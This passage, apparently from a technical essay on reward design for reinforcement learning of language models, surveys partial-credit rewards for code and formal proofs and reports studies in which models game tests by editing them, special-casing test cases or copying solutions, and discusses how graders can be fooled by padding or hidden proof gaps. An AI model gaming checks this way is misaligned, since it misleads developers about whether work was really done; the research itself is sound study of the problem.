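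### Why passing every test is also a proxy

A program earns the binary reward by passing the tests, which it can do without being correct. If the tests are right, every correct program passes them, but for any finite list of tests, so does a program that stores the expected answers and looks them up. Ten stored answers are enough for the second-largest-value task.

A model can earn even the binary reward with a program that passes the tests but doesn't meet the specification. Adding tests rules out more of these programs, but can't rule out all of them when the number of possible inputs is unlimited. If the program has access to the tests, it may also earn the reward by changing them.

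*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap using the number puzzle Countdown. The model received one file with the puzzle and another with the check, and it could edit both. The training reward came mainly from a binary check of the edited files, with a basic reward for formatting. A second check, which did not affect the reward, compared the model's answer with the original puzzle. An answer that passed the first check but failed the second counted as gaming.

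Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to game the check. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, so a loophole in a binary reward doesn't always lead to gaming.

The results changed when Khalifa and colleagues first trained models to imitate solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept only the solutions that passed the check, as is common, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained were cheating solutions. After imitation, the models still almost never gamed the check. Reinforcement learning then raised the gaming rate of two of them above 96%, while a third model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero.

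Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of solutions that cheated while keeping the total at 2,000. Models started gaming later when 5% of the solutions cheated than when 10% or 20% did. As gaming spread in the earlier experiments, some models stopped improving at the real puzzles and others got worse at them. The researchers conclude that gaming competes with solving and can displace it.

Programs that game the check can also become common during training even if the model rarely writes them at first. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let a program replace the tests with its own. An earlier study with the same model and loophole found that, before training, the model gamed or tried to game the tests in 0.09% of its answers. Averaged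 over three runs, it gamed about 79% of the evaluation problems after training with the loophole and about 0% after training without it.

The starting rate of 0.09% happens to equal the lowest starting accuracy from which Boruch-Gruszecki's models learned to solve problems properly. A binary reward can amplify a rare success whether it is real or not. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when gaming began to spread, so a gamed program that works reliably earns nearly three times the average correctness reward of an honest attempt.

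### How often finished models game tests

In these experiments, the researchers could compare the reward with the true result, but for most programming tasks nobody knows which passing programs are wrong. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They either altered one expected answer or added a test that conflicted with another. They told models to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

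On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. The methods included editing the tests and recognising particular test cases.

The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on what the model could do:

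- **Instructions:** On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, a loose prompt led GPT-5 to game 92% of the tasks. A strict one, which told it to stop and report faulty tests, lowered this to 1%. The strict prompt only lowered the rate for another model, o3, from over 85% to 33%.
- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests reduced gaming on SWE-bench almost to zero but also lowered scores on the normal tasks. Read-only tests restored those scores but didn't stop models from recognising particular cases.
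- **Repeated attempts:** Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average gaming rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.
- **A way to give up:** Letting models flag a task for human attention lowered gaming on those tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates come from 2025 models on tasks that can't be passed honestly, and a model might cheat less when it can find a real solution. *ImpossibleBench* also tests finished models, so it can't identify which training rewards caused this behavior. Still, the effect of letting models give up is consistent with the arithmetic of partial credit, because a model that can score only by passing loses no points by gaming a task it would otherwise certainly fail.

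### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also reject correct programs by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that reviewers selected for quality. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes a review of 138 of these tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

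OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one specific implementation. In one example, the tests import a function named get_annotation. If a program has no function with that name, the import fails before the tests can check what the program does.

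Other tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't mention. OpenAI gives the example of a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate faults. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In a LessWrong discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names of the original solution. The two estimates may use different definitions of a faulty task.

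Models could also pass tasks in the same benchmark without solving them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026), the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

These audits concern benchmarks, but the same faults would distort a training reward. Suppose one of a problem's ten tests has the wrong expected answer. In a group of 16 programs, five are correct and pass the other nine tests, ten are poor and pass five, and one special-cases the faulty test and passes all ten.

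| Program | Minus the mean, binary reward | Minus the mean, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the faulty test | +0.94 | +0.34 |
| Correct | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Poor | −0.06 | −0.16 |

The binary reward reinforces only the program that games the faulty test, and makes the correct programs less likely along with the poor ones. The pass rate also reinforces the correct programs, but it still gives the gamed program the highest reward. If no program games the test, the binary reward has no effect, while the pass rate still reinforces the correct programs.

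Partial credit can therefore make a reward less sensitive to an occasional faulty test. It wouldn't help with a fault like the missing get_annotation function if the import error stopped every test, since a correct program would then pass none of them.

### Whether graded rewards add to gaming

Few studies directly compare gaming under graded and binary rewards. Wong and colleagues did so using the loophole that lets a program replace the tests. Their standard reward gave 3 for passing every test and 0.5 for code that compiled, so it was binary apart from the small credit for compiling. They compared it with a version that rewarded correctness in proportion to the number of tests passed, and ran each experiment ten times.

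Models trained with the graded reward started gaming slightly later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The final amount of gaming was almost the same. The first gamed program appeared at about the same time under both rewards, but gaming then took a little longer to spread under the graded one.

They attribute the delay to the size of the updates. Suppose that, in a group of 16 programs, one games the tests and gets full marks, while five of the others pass 20% of the tests, five pass 40% and five pass 60%. The gaming program's advantage is about +3.9 under a binary reward, which counts the other 15 as failures, but only about +2.6 under the pass rate. But an exact solution gets the same full marks, so a graded reward would weaken the update towards a first exact solution just as much.

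Graded rewards did cause a different problem in two runs, one with the loophole and one without. The model's answers suddenly grew until they hit the length limit and were useless. This didn't happen with the binary reward unless the researchers also used an automatic monitor to penalise the model. They suggest that on some hard problems, the graded reward ranked partly correct answers below long, useless ones. Their version of GRPO may also have contributed, because it spreads the penalty for a bad answer over its length, so each token of a long answer is penalised less.

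Adding easier problems reduced gaming in these experiments. Gaming stayed lower even when training on the easier set ran twice as long, for 800 steps, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed it.

The comparison covers only a loophole that earns full marks under either reward. The Agnostics experiment suggests that partial credit can also create gaming that wasn't worthwhile under a binary reward, where a program that prints "0" usually earns nothing. Similarly, a program that stores the answers to three of ten tests earns 0.3 under the pass rate and nothing under the binary reward. Partial credit also benefits brute-force programs with high pass rates, though these are usually real attempts to solve the task.

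Wong and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much a pass-rate reward encourages models to store some of the answers. Neither does Wang and colleagues' comparison of pass-rate and binary rewards, which measured how many problems the models solved, not how often they gamed the tests.

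## Giving credit for lemmas and steps of a proof

A program can pass a test by luck or by storing the expected answer. A formal proof leaves much less room for this, because a proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. Designers can therefore give partial credit for statements that are certainly true. But a model can produce any number of true statements that don't help prove the theorem.

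### Lean, tactics and lemmas

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A proof starts with one goal, the statement of the theorem. The person writing the proof enters a series of commands called tactics, each of which closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain and Lean's core, the kernel, accepts the result.

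Authors usually break a long proof into lemmas. This sketch concerns the theorem that n² + n is even for every natural number n:

```
theorem even_sum (n : ℕ) : Even (n^2 + n) := by
  have h1 : n^2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by sorry
  rw [h1]
  exact h2
```

Each line that starts with `have` states a lemma, and `sorry` is a placeholder for its missing proof. Lean accepts the lemma with a warning and checks the rest, so it can confirm that the theorem follows from the two lemmas before anyone has proved them. A finished proof can't contain `sorry`. Here the tactic `ring`, which does routine algebra, proves h1, and h2 holds because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

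Splitting a proof into lemmas can greatly reduce the search needed to find it. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time, and 32 attempts have a 31% chance of including a success. If the proof is split into four lemmas of five steps each, and the model makes eight attempts at each lemma, it proves all four 84% of the time, and each attempt is a quarter as long.

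This calculation assumes that someone has found the right lemmas, which is often the hard part. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes several systems that work from sketches with holes, but says that breaking realistic goals into smaller ones is still a significant challenge for language models.

Lean checks that a lemma's proof is correct, but not that the lemma is useful. If the goal is to show that n² + n is even, Lean would accept a proof that n² is at least zero, which takes one tactic and doesn't help. A model could also propose the theorem itself as its only lemma. The theorem then follows in one step, but proving the lemma is as hard as proving the theorem. A designer who gives credit for lemmas has to deal with both cases.

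### Credit for single tactics

When a proof fails, Lean reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun (2026) turned these reports into rewards in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. They call this first-error propagation and justify it by arguing that the model wrote everything after the error as a continuation of an invalid proof.

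They then subtract the group's mean binary reward from each tactic's score and add the result to the usual group-relative advantage, but only on the tactic's first token. This token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it determines what kind of step the model takes.

They sampled four proofs for each theorem. If one of the four succeeds, the mean binary reward is 0.25 and the first tokens receive these advantages:

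| Tactic | From the whole proof | From the tactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Before the error in a failed proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At or after the error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

So a sound tactic in a failed proof gets no positive reward, and training makes it less likely. The reduction is only slightly smaller than for a tactic that causes an error.

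The difference matters more when all four proofs fail. The binary reward then gives no signal, while sound tactics get −0.05 and the others −0.1. Lowering the reward for every option by the same amount has no effect on average, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens must still add up to one. The remaining difference of 0.05 moves the model towards tactics that Lean accepts. On a theorem that it never proves, the model learns only to prefer these tactics, whether or not they bring the proof closer to completion.

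Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples. They tested it on MiniF2F, which has 244 test problems mostly from school competitions, and on ProofNet, which has 186 from undergraduate textbooks. Each score is the share of problems the model proved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
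| Binary reward | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores alone | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Binary reward and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| The same, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

The combination gained 2.5 points on MiniF2F and nothing on ProofNet. The binary reward alone produced nearly half of the MiniF2F gain, so the tactic scores added 1.3 points, or about three problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the combination raised the ProofNet result from 17.2% to 18.6%, but this is also only about three problems. On a second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, adding the tactic scores to the binary reward raised the results with 64 attempts per problem by 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

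In the last row of the table, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.1, so the reward no longer distinguishes sound tactics from faulty ones. Yet the model reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the standard version, at 57.7% against 57.1%. Most of the MiniF2F gain therefore can't come from Lean's reports about individual tactics. It probably comes from the extra weight on each tactic's first token, which applies the result for the whole proof again at the points where the model chooses its next tactic. Kim and Yun's other tests fit this explanation. The MiniF2F result fell from 59.2% to 57.8% when they spread the same scores over all of a tactic's tokens, and to 57.5% when they put them on the last token. On ProofNet, distinguishing sound tactics from faulty ones may have helped a little, since equal penalties lowered the result by about one point with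 either number of attempts.

First-error propagation seems to help too. Without it, the results at 64 attempts were 58.2% on MiniF2F and 18.3% on ProofNet. But the rule can penalise sound work. A proof of an "if and only if" statement has two independent halves, and Lean, which stores a proof as a tree, can treat them separately. Under Kim and Yun's rule, an error in the first half makes every tactic in the second half count as faulty.

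One of Kim and Yun's failed proofs shows that their scores don't reflect how much progress a step makes. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The call failed because `omega` can't reason about an unknown function. The nine equations were true, and Lean accepted every step that produced them, but they made no real progress towards the answer. Kim and Yun write that their method doesn't penalise these earlier steps, but their formula gives each one −0.05. It would give the same score to a step that had nearly solved the problem.

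An appendix relates the scores to potential-based shaping, where the potential of an unfinished proof is its chance of success. Kim and Yun claim no guarantee from this, and their construction can't provide one, because the guarantee requires a fixed potential for each state. They set the potential to zero at the end of each proof and work backwards from the scores, so a state's potential depends on the tactics that follow it. For example, the bare theorem, where every proof starts, has a potential of 0.3 if four sound tactics and a faulty one follow, but 0.1 if the model fails on its only tactic.

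### Rewards for the form of a successful proof

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Lean's detailed output differently. All failed proofs got the same reward, but a successful proof could earn extra for its form. They tested three kinds of extra reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how many MiniF2F problems it proved with 32 attempts at each.

| Reward | MiniF2F |
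|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 63.1% |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% |
| Extra for the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Extra for powerful tactics | 68.0% |
| Extra for reducing the number of open goals | 67.2% |

The differences from the simple reward are two more problems, one fewer and three fewer. Ji and colleagues conclude that success and failure are enough.

None of the three rewards gives partial credit, because none distinguishes between failed proofs. Ji and colleagues also trained only on theorems the model could already prove in an eighth to a half of its attempts, and dropped any group in which all the proofs succeeded or all failed. Their experiment therefore can't show whether graded rewards help on theorems the model never proves, but it does show that a plausible measure of quality can be a poor guide. The reward for open goals credits each tactic that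 leaves fewer goals than before, so a tactic that splits a hard goal into two easier ones gets no credit, even though that step may make the proof possible. Ji and colleagues also describe short proofs as more elegant, but their formula for the tactic-count reward, as printed, adds the number of tactics, which would favour long ones.

They had more success giving the model Lean's error messages as text. The model writes a proof and, if it fails, reads the message and tries again. Trained this way, it reached the 68.4% in the table, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward reached 65.5%. The second try accounts for the difference, since the first proofs alone solved 64.7%. An error message can show what went wrong and where, and reducing it to a number loses much of that information.

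### Credit for proved lemmas

Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, give credit for larger pieces, the lemmas that a model proposes and proves while attempting a theorem. Training uses the proof of a lemma even if the model fails to prove the theorem. They compare this to how mathematicians prove standalone lemmas while working on an open problem.

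They worked in Isabelle, another proof assistant, with a model of 7 billion parameters. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a proof of a theorem and can state new lemmas inside it.
2. It tries to prove each lemma separately, and those proofs can state lemmas of their own. The result is a tree with the theorem at the root.
3. Isabelle checks each proof in the tree on the assumption that the lemmas stated in it are true, using the same `sorry` placeholder as Lean. A proof that passes is locally correct.
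4. If all the lemmas below it also have correct proofs, the proof is globally correct and its reward is 1. Otherwise its reward is 0.
5. The model trains on every locally correct proof, with a weight that depends on how likely it is to prove the lemmas.

A second network, trained on the rewards, estimates that likelihood. The weight is the product of its estimates for all the lemmas in a proof, reduced a little for length. If a proof uses three lemmas, each with an estimate of 0.8, the weight before the reduction is about 0.51. A fourth such lemma would lower it to about 0.41. A model therefore gains nothing by adding unnecessary lemmas.

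Dong and colleagues filter out useless lemmas in two ways. If a lemma directly implies the theorem, for instance because it has the same statement, they discard the example. If the proof still works without a lemma, they delete the lemma from the proof before training.

The way the method assigns credit probably matters as much as the filters. Proving a lemma and proposing it are separate training examples. Training on a proved lemma makes the model better at proving it when asked. The decision to propose the lemma is part of the theorem's proof, which has zero weight unless it is locally correct. A model that fills a failed proof with easy lemmas therefore gets practice in proving them, but the method doesn't train it to propose more of them. A score that adds up the lemmas in an attempt would reward proposing them, as in the earlier example where a reliable four-lemma dead end earned more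 than an occasional complete proof.

Dong and colleagues tested their models on theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library for Isabelle, after removing the human-written lemmas that led up to each theorem. One test set had about 4,300 theorems, and another had about 2,000 more recently submitted ones. They also tested on MiniF2F. The table gives results for 16 attempts per theorem on the library and 64 on MiniF2F.

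| Model | Main test set | Newer theorems | MiniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no lemmas | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no lemmas | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Imitation, with lemmas | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with lemmas | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

The paper's main result is a rise from 40.8% to 45.5%. But learning to propose lemmas by imitation had first lowered the score, and the best model without lemmas reached 43.4%. The gain over that model is 2.1 points, or about 90 theorems. The gain is only 0.1 points on the newer theorems, and on MiniF2F the model with lemmas scores 1.3 points lower.

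The gain on the main test set seems to come from the lemmas, since reinforcement learning without them made the model slightly worse on all three sets. Of the lemmas proved during training, 37.7% were not in the original data. Most of the improvement was on theorems whose human proofs needed few layers of lemmas, and the model still could not prove those that needed many.

Dong and colleagues suggest that competition problems like those in MiniF2F don't usually call for lemmas. The next system makes that explanation doubtful.

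### Subgoals in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and later provers

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a much larger general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, to find lemmas. For each theorem, it wrote an informal plan and a Lean sketch in which every lemma ended in `sorry`. A prover with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove the lemmas one at a time, and could use earlier lemmas to prove later ones. When it proved them all, a program combined the proofs into a complete proof of the theorem.

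For the next stage of training, Ren and colleagues kept only problems where the small prover had failed to prove the theorem directly but had proved every lemma. This yielded several hundred complete proofs. The selection also excludes restated theorems, though they don't present it as a filter. If the only lemma were the theorem itself, the prover would have to prove the statement it had failed to prove. An irrelevant lemma could still be included, but only alongside others that were enough to complete the proof.

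So a lemma earned no reward in this stage unless it was part of a complete proof. Ren and colleagues also used the lemmas as extra training theorems, which makes them part of a curriculum. The small prover succeeded with lemmas on problems it couldn't prove whole, which also suggests that lemmas can help with competition problems when a strong enough model chooses them.

Ren and colleagues trained the final model, which has 671 billion parameters, to imitate these proofs together with DeepSeek-V3's plans. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using 32 proofs per theorem and a mainly binary reward. Because the model's proofs often departed from the lemmas in its own plan, they added a consistency reward early in this stage that penalised proofs for leaving out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex multi-step theorems, but give no figures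 for training without it.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192, the best results at the time. We can't tell from these scores how much the lemmas helped, because the model was also far larger than most of its competitors. The same model proved 73.8% in 32 attempts without written reasoning, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lemmas either, because its answers were about nine times as long with reasoning.

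Researchers have also used lemmas without rewarding them. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) presents Delta Prover, in which a general-purpose model works with Lean without special training for the task. The model has no lemma reward to game, but it also doesn't learn from the lemmas it proves. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* combines lemmas with training. According to its abstract, the success rate of whole-proof generation falls exponentially with the length of the proof, while generating proofs lemma by lemma lets reinforcement learning keep improving where it had stalled. It also reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to decompose proofs. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' main result and suggests that lemmas can help in Lean too, but it doesn't follow that rewarding each lemma would help.

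### Gaming that researchers have seen

The clearest examples of credit without progress in these studies come from Dong and colleagues, who read some of the lemmas their model proposed during training. They mostly looked at easier theorems because they had to understand the lemmas.

Some lemmas were good, such as a pair the model proposed for finding the size of a set after adding an element. One covered an element already in the set, the other covered a new one, and the model then combined them. Other lemmas only reworded one from the training data. One stated that if A is a subset of B, then A is no larger than B, with the assumption on a separate line. The filters didn't remove it because they compare a lemma with the theorem above it, not with the rest of the library. Dong and colleagues regard such lemmas as extra practice material rather than a fault.

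For the theorem that the shortest path from a point to itself has length zero, the model also proposed the lemma that the shortest path between two points is no longer than any other path between them. It proved the lemma but made mistakes in its proof of the theorem, and training used the lemma anyway. The filter for unneeded lemmas doesn't help in such cases because it checks whether the proof of the theorem still works without the lemma, and this proof didn't work even with it.

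These examples are much less severe than the programs that always print "0", because the model still attempted to prove theorems and its score on the main test set went up. Dong and colleagues note that the model's lemmas rarely involved complex ideas, which they attribute to the size of the model and dataset and to the many basic facts among the human-written lemmas. Credit for easy lemmas could also have contributed, but they didn't test this.

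Other loopholes follow from the rules of these methods, though none of the papers reports a model using them:

- **Slow proofs.** Kim and Yun stop checking a proof after 15 seconds and give it a score of zero, for the whole and for each tactic. When every proof in a group fails, zero is the highest score available, so a proof that is too slow to check does better than one made of sound tactics. The average length of their model's proofs stayed stable, so there is no sign that it learned to run out the clock.
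- **False lemmas.** A false lemma can make a theorem easy to prove. Dong and colleagues' filter catches it if it implies the theorem by itself. Otherwise the estimating network has to recognise that the lemma is unlikely to have a proof, and a model might find false lemmas that the network overrates.
- **Thin plans.** A model that loses reward for leaving out planned lemmas can avoid the penalty by planning fewer or easier ones. Ren and colleagues used this penalty only early in training, and a thin plan doesn't help to earn the binary reward.

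Loopholes that go unused in short training runs may still be exploited in longer ones. Kim and Yun trained on only 10,000 examples for less than a day, and Dong and colleagues ran only 20 rounds. As with the test-editing programs, rare tricks could spread with more training.

### Adding up the steps or taking the weakest

A designer who has scored each step from 0 to 1 still has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one model writes a correct proof in five steps. A second makes a mistake in one of its five steps and gets 0.2 for that step. A third makes the same mistake but adds 15 true statements irrelevant to the theorem. A fourth writes one true statement and stops.

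| Proof | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| One mistake, 5 steps | 4.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| One mistake, padded to 20 steps | 19.2 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| One true statement, unfinished | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Under the sum, the padded proof scores almost four times as high as the correct one, because each true statement adds to the total, as each lap did in the bicycle example. The average removes most of the benefit of padding, but extra true statements still dilute the mistake and raise the score from 0.84 to 0.96. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, so padding has no effect.

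However, the minimum gives the unfinished proof full marks, because a single safe statement contains no weak step. It therefore needs a separate check that the proof is complete. With a checker like Lean that either accepts or rejects each step, the minimum combined with that check is the same as the binary reward, so it has the same problem that partial credit was meant to solve. The minimum helps only when the scores for steps can take intermediate values, as they can when a learned model judges the proof.

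Dong and colleagues' product, like the minimum, falls sharply when one part is weak, but it also falls with every additional uncertain part. This discourages padding but also penalizes long, correct proofs. If a network assigns 95% confidence to each of 20 necessary lemmas, the product is 0.36, while the minimum is 0.95.

Summing penalties over tactics favours short attempts. With Kim and Yun's scores, a failed attempt with 20 sound tactics and one faulty one would total −1.1, while an attempt that fails on its only tactic would total −0.1. A model could then raise its score by giving up early on theorems it can't prove. Among successful proofs, the sum would favour longer ones, because each tactic scores 1.

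Kim and Yun avoided both by crediting each tactic only with its own score. They also tried the usual alternative in reinforcement learning, which credits each step with the total reward from that point on. With 64 attempts, the alternative scored 57.5% on MiniF2F and 18.6% on ProofNet, compared with 59.2% and 19.0% for their method. They report that it also made training less stable, which could explain the lower scores without any padding or giving up. The comparison is a reason to be wary of summing rewards here, but it didn't include taking the minimum.

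### Informal proofs and fallible graders

Most mathematicians write informal proofs, in ordinary language and standard notation. Language models have seen far more text of this kind than formal proofs, and *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites this as an advantage of informal proving. But a program like Lean can't check an informal proof, so another language model often grades it instead, perhaps giving full marks for a complete proof, half for one with a gap and none for the rest. Dong and colleagues point out that such graders are prone to errors.

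Grading errors do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 100 attempts, and the grader gives full marks to every correct proof and to one in 20 flawed ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and 495 are flawed but get full marks. About five in six proofs with full marks are therefore wrong, and training makes these wrong proofs more likely. If the model instead succeeded half the time, only one in 21 proofs with full marks would be wrong. So a grader that works well on problems the model can already solve may reward mostly flawed proofs on harder problems, where a reliable training signal would be most useful.

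A model may settle for half marks instead of attempting a complete proof, a risk with any safe partial reward. When a human-written scheme awards points for particular steps, a model can also collect points for the standard opening moves of a problem, much as programs can earn credit by passing only the easy tests.

Using several graders can reduce the errors. If three graders each pass a flawed proof 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three pass it about once in 8,000 times, so taking the lowest of their marks would remove nearly all the false full marks. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A style of argument that gets a flawed proof past one copy will often get it past the others, and training makes the styles that pass more common.

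Gaps are harder to detect in informal proofs than in Lean. An author who leaves out a step in Lean has to write `sorry`, and the checker reports it. In an informal proof, the author can write "it clearly follows that", and the grader has to work out whether it does. A vague sentence may be harder to mark down than a definite false claim, so a model that can't prove the central step might score higher by hiding the gap than by attempting the step.

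## Training on easier problems, sub-tasks and half-finished solutions

A designer who distrusts partial credit can keep a binary reward for exact solutions and change what the model practises on. The model might finish solutions that someone else began, learn the parts of a task one at a time, or work on easier problems of the same kind. But the model is then no longer practising the task the designer cares about, and what it learns may not transfer to that task.

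### Starting near the end

In the earlier example with ten coin-flip steps, a model completes about one program in 1,000 attempts. If the designer supplies the first nine steps, the model only has to write the last, and half its attempts succeed. Once it has learned that step, the designer supplies eight steps, then seven, and so on, until the model writes all ten itself.

The model has to master each stage before moving on. In a ten-step solution, a model trained on the last nine steps might get step one right half the time when it first has to write it. If it gets each of the other nine right 90% of the time, 19% of its attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.9^9). If the designer moved on whenever a step reached 60%, only about 0.5% succeed.

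Reverse curricula like this predate their use in language models. Florensa and colleagues published *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* in 2017. In 2018, Salimans and Chen started a learner near the end of an expert's demonstration and gradually moved the starting point back. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025). They note that a 2024 study by Havrilla and colleagues had already tried it on reasoning problems, with negligible gains.

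Their method, AdaBack, adjusts the length of the supplied part (the prefix) separately for each problem:

1. Each problem has a range for the share of the worked solution to reveal, initially 0% to 100%. The training program picks a share at random from this range.
2. The model completes the solution several times, and the program averages the rewards.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the share just used becomes the bottom of the range, so the next prefix is at least as long.
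4. Otherwise that share becomes the top of the range, and the bottom returns to zero.

With a threshold of 50%, if the model fails when shown the first 60% of a solution, the program next reveals between 60% and 100%. If the model then succeeds with 80%, the program next reveals anywhere from 0% to 80%. The program also occasionally reveals nothing, because the finished model will have to solve problems without a prefix.

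Amani and colleagues compared AdaBack with ordinary reinforcement learning on several sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8k, which contains school word problems. They also rewrote GSM8k in base 7, and joined its problems in pairs to make longer ones. The table shows test accuracy for a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | DeepScaleR | MATH | GSM8k | GSM8k, base 7 | GSM8k, pairs |
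|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 15.0% | 63.7% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 9.1% | 17.7% | 72.7% | 45.4% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack | 10.6% | 19.1% | 73.3% | 43.9% | 49.2% |
| Imitation, then AdaBack | 12.5% | 19.9% | 70.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% |

The second row is a fairer comparison for AdaBack than the first, because AdaBack uses the worked solutions and reinforcement learning alone doesn't. AdaBack alone scores higher than the second row on four of the five sets, by 0.6 to 6.5 points, and 1.5 points lower in base 7. On the paired problems, reinforcement learning alone made no progress, while AdaBack reached 49.2% without any imitation.

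AdaBack made no difference when the model could solve nearly all the training problems within a few hundred steps, as a Llama model trained to follow instructions did on MATH. Its adaptive schedule isn't always necessary either. An older method, R3, cuts every worked solution at fixed points and mixes the resulting exercises together. It scored slightly higher than AdaBack on GSM8k (74.2% against 73.3%), about the same on MATH and a point lower on DeepScaleR.

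### Short prefixes for very hard problems

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used prefixes on problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix of a human or other reference solution from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they chose a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained on an equal mix of the problems with and without their prefixes, and kept each prefix the same length throughout.

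On the hard training problems, the model solved 10% more with this method than with standard reinforcement learning, measured by pass@16. On the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions, the method reached up to 58% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the untrained model. Because the competition baseline is the untrained model, those gains include whatever standard reinforcement learning would have added.

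A designer without reference solutions can use the model's own. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) samples the original model many times to collect successful attempts, then trains the model to continue from prefixes of those attempts. On hard problems, this method reached the same training reward twice as fast as imitating the successful attempts and then using reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used for sampling. The final reward was three times as high. But the method requires at least one successful attempt at each problem, so a problem that no available model ever solves still needs outside help.

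### What the model doesn't learn from a prefix

A model can become good at finishing solutions without becoming able to start them. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) makes the distinction with the chain rule of probability. If h is the prefix, z the rest of the solution and x the problem, then

log P(h and z | x) = log P(h | x) + log P(z | x, h)

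Training only on continuations raises the second term. Suppose a model writes a usable first half only once in 1,000 attempts and has no other route to the answer. If training raises its success rate on continuations from 1% to 80%, its success rate on the full problem rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. About 99% of groups of 16 attempts would still contain no success.

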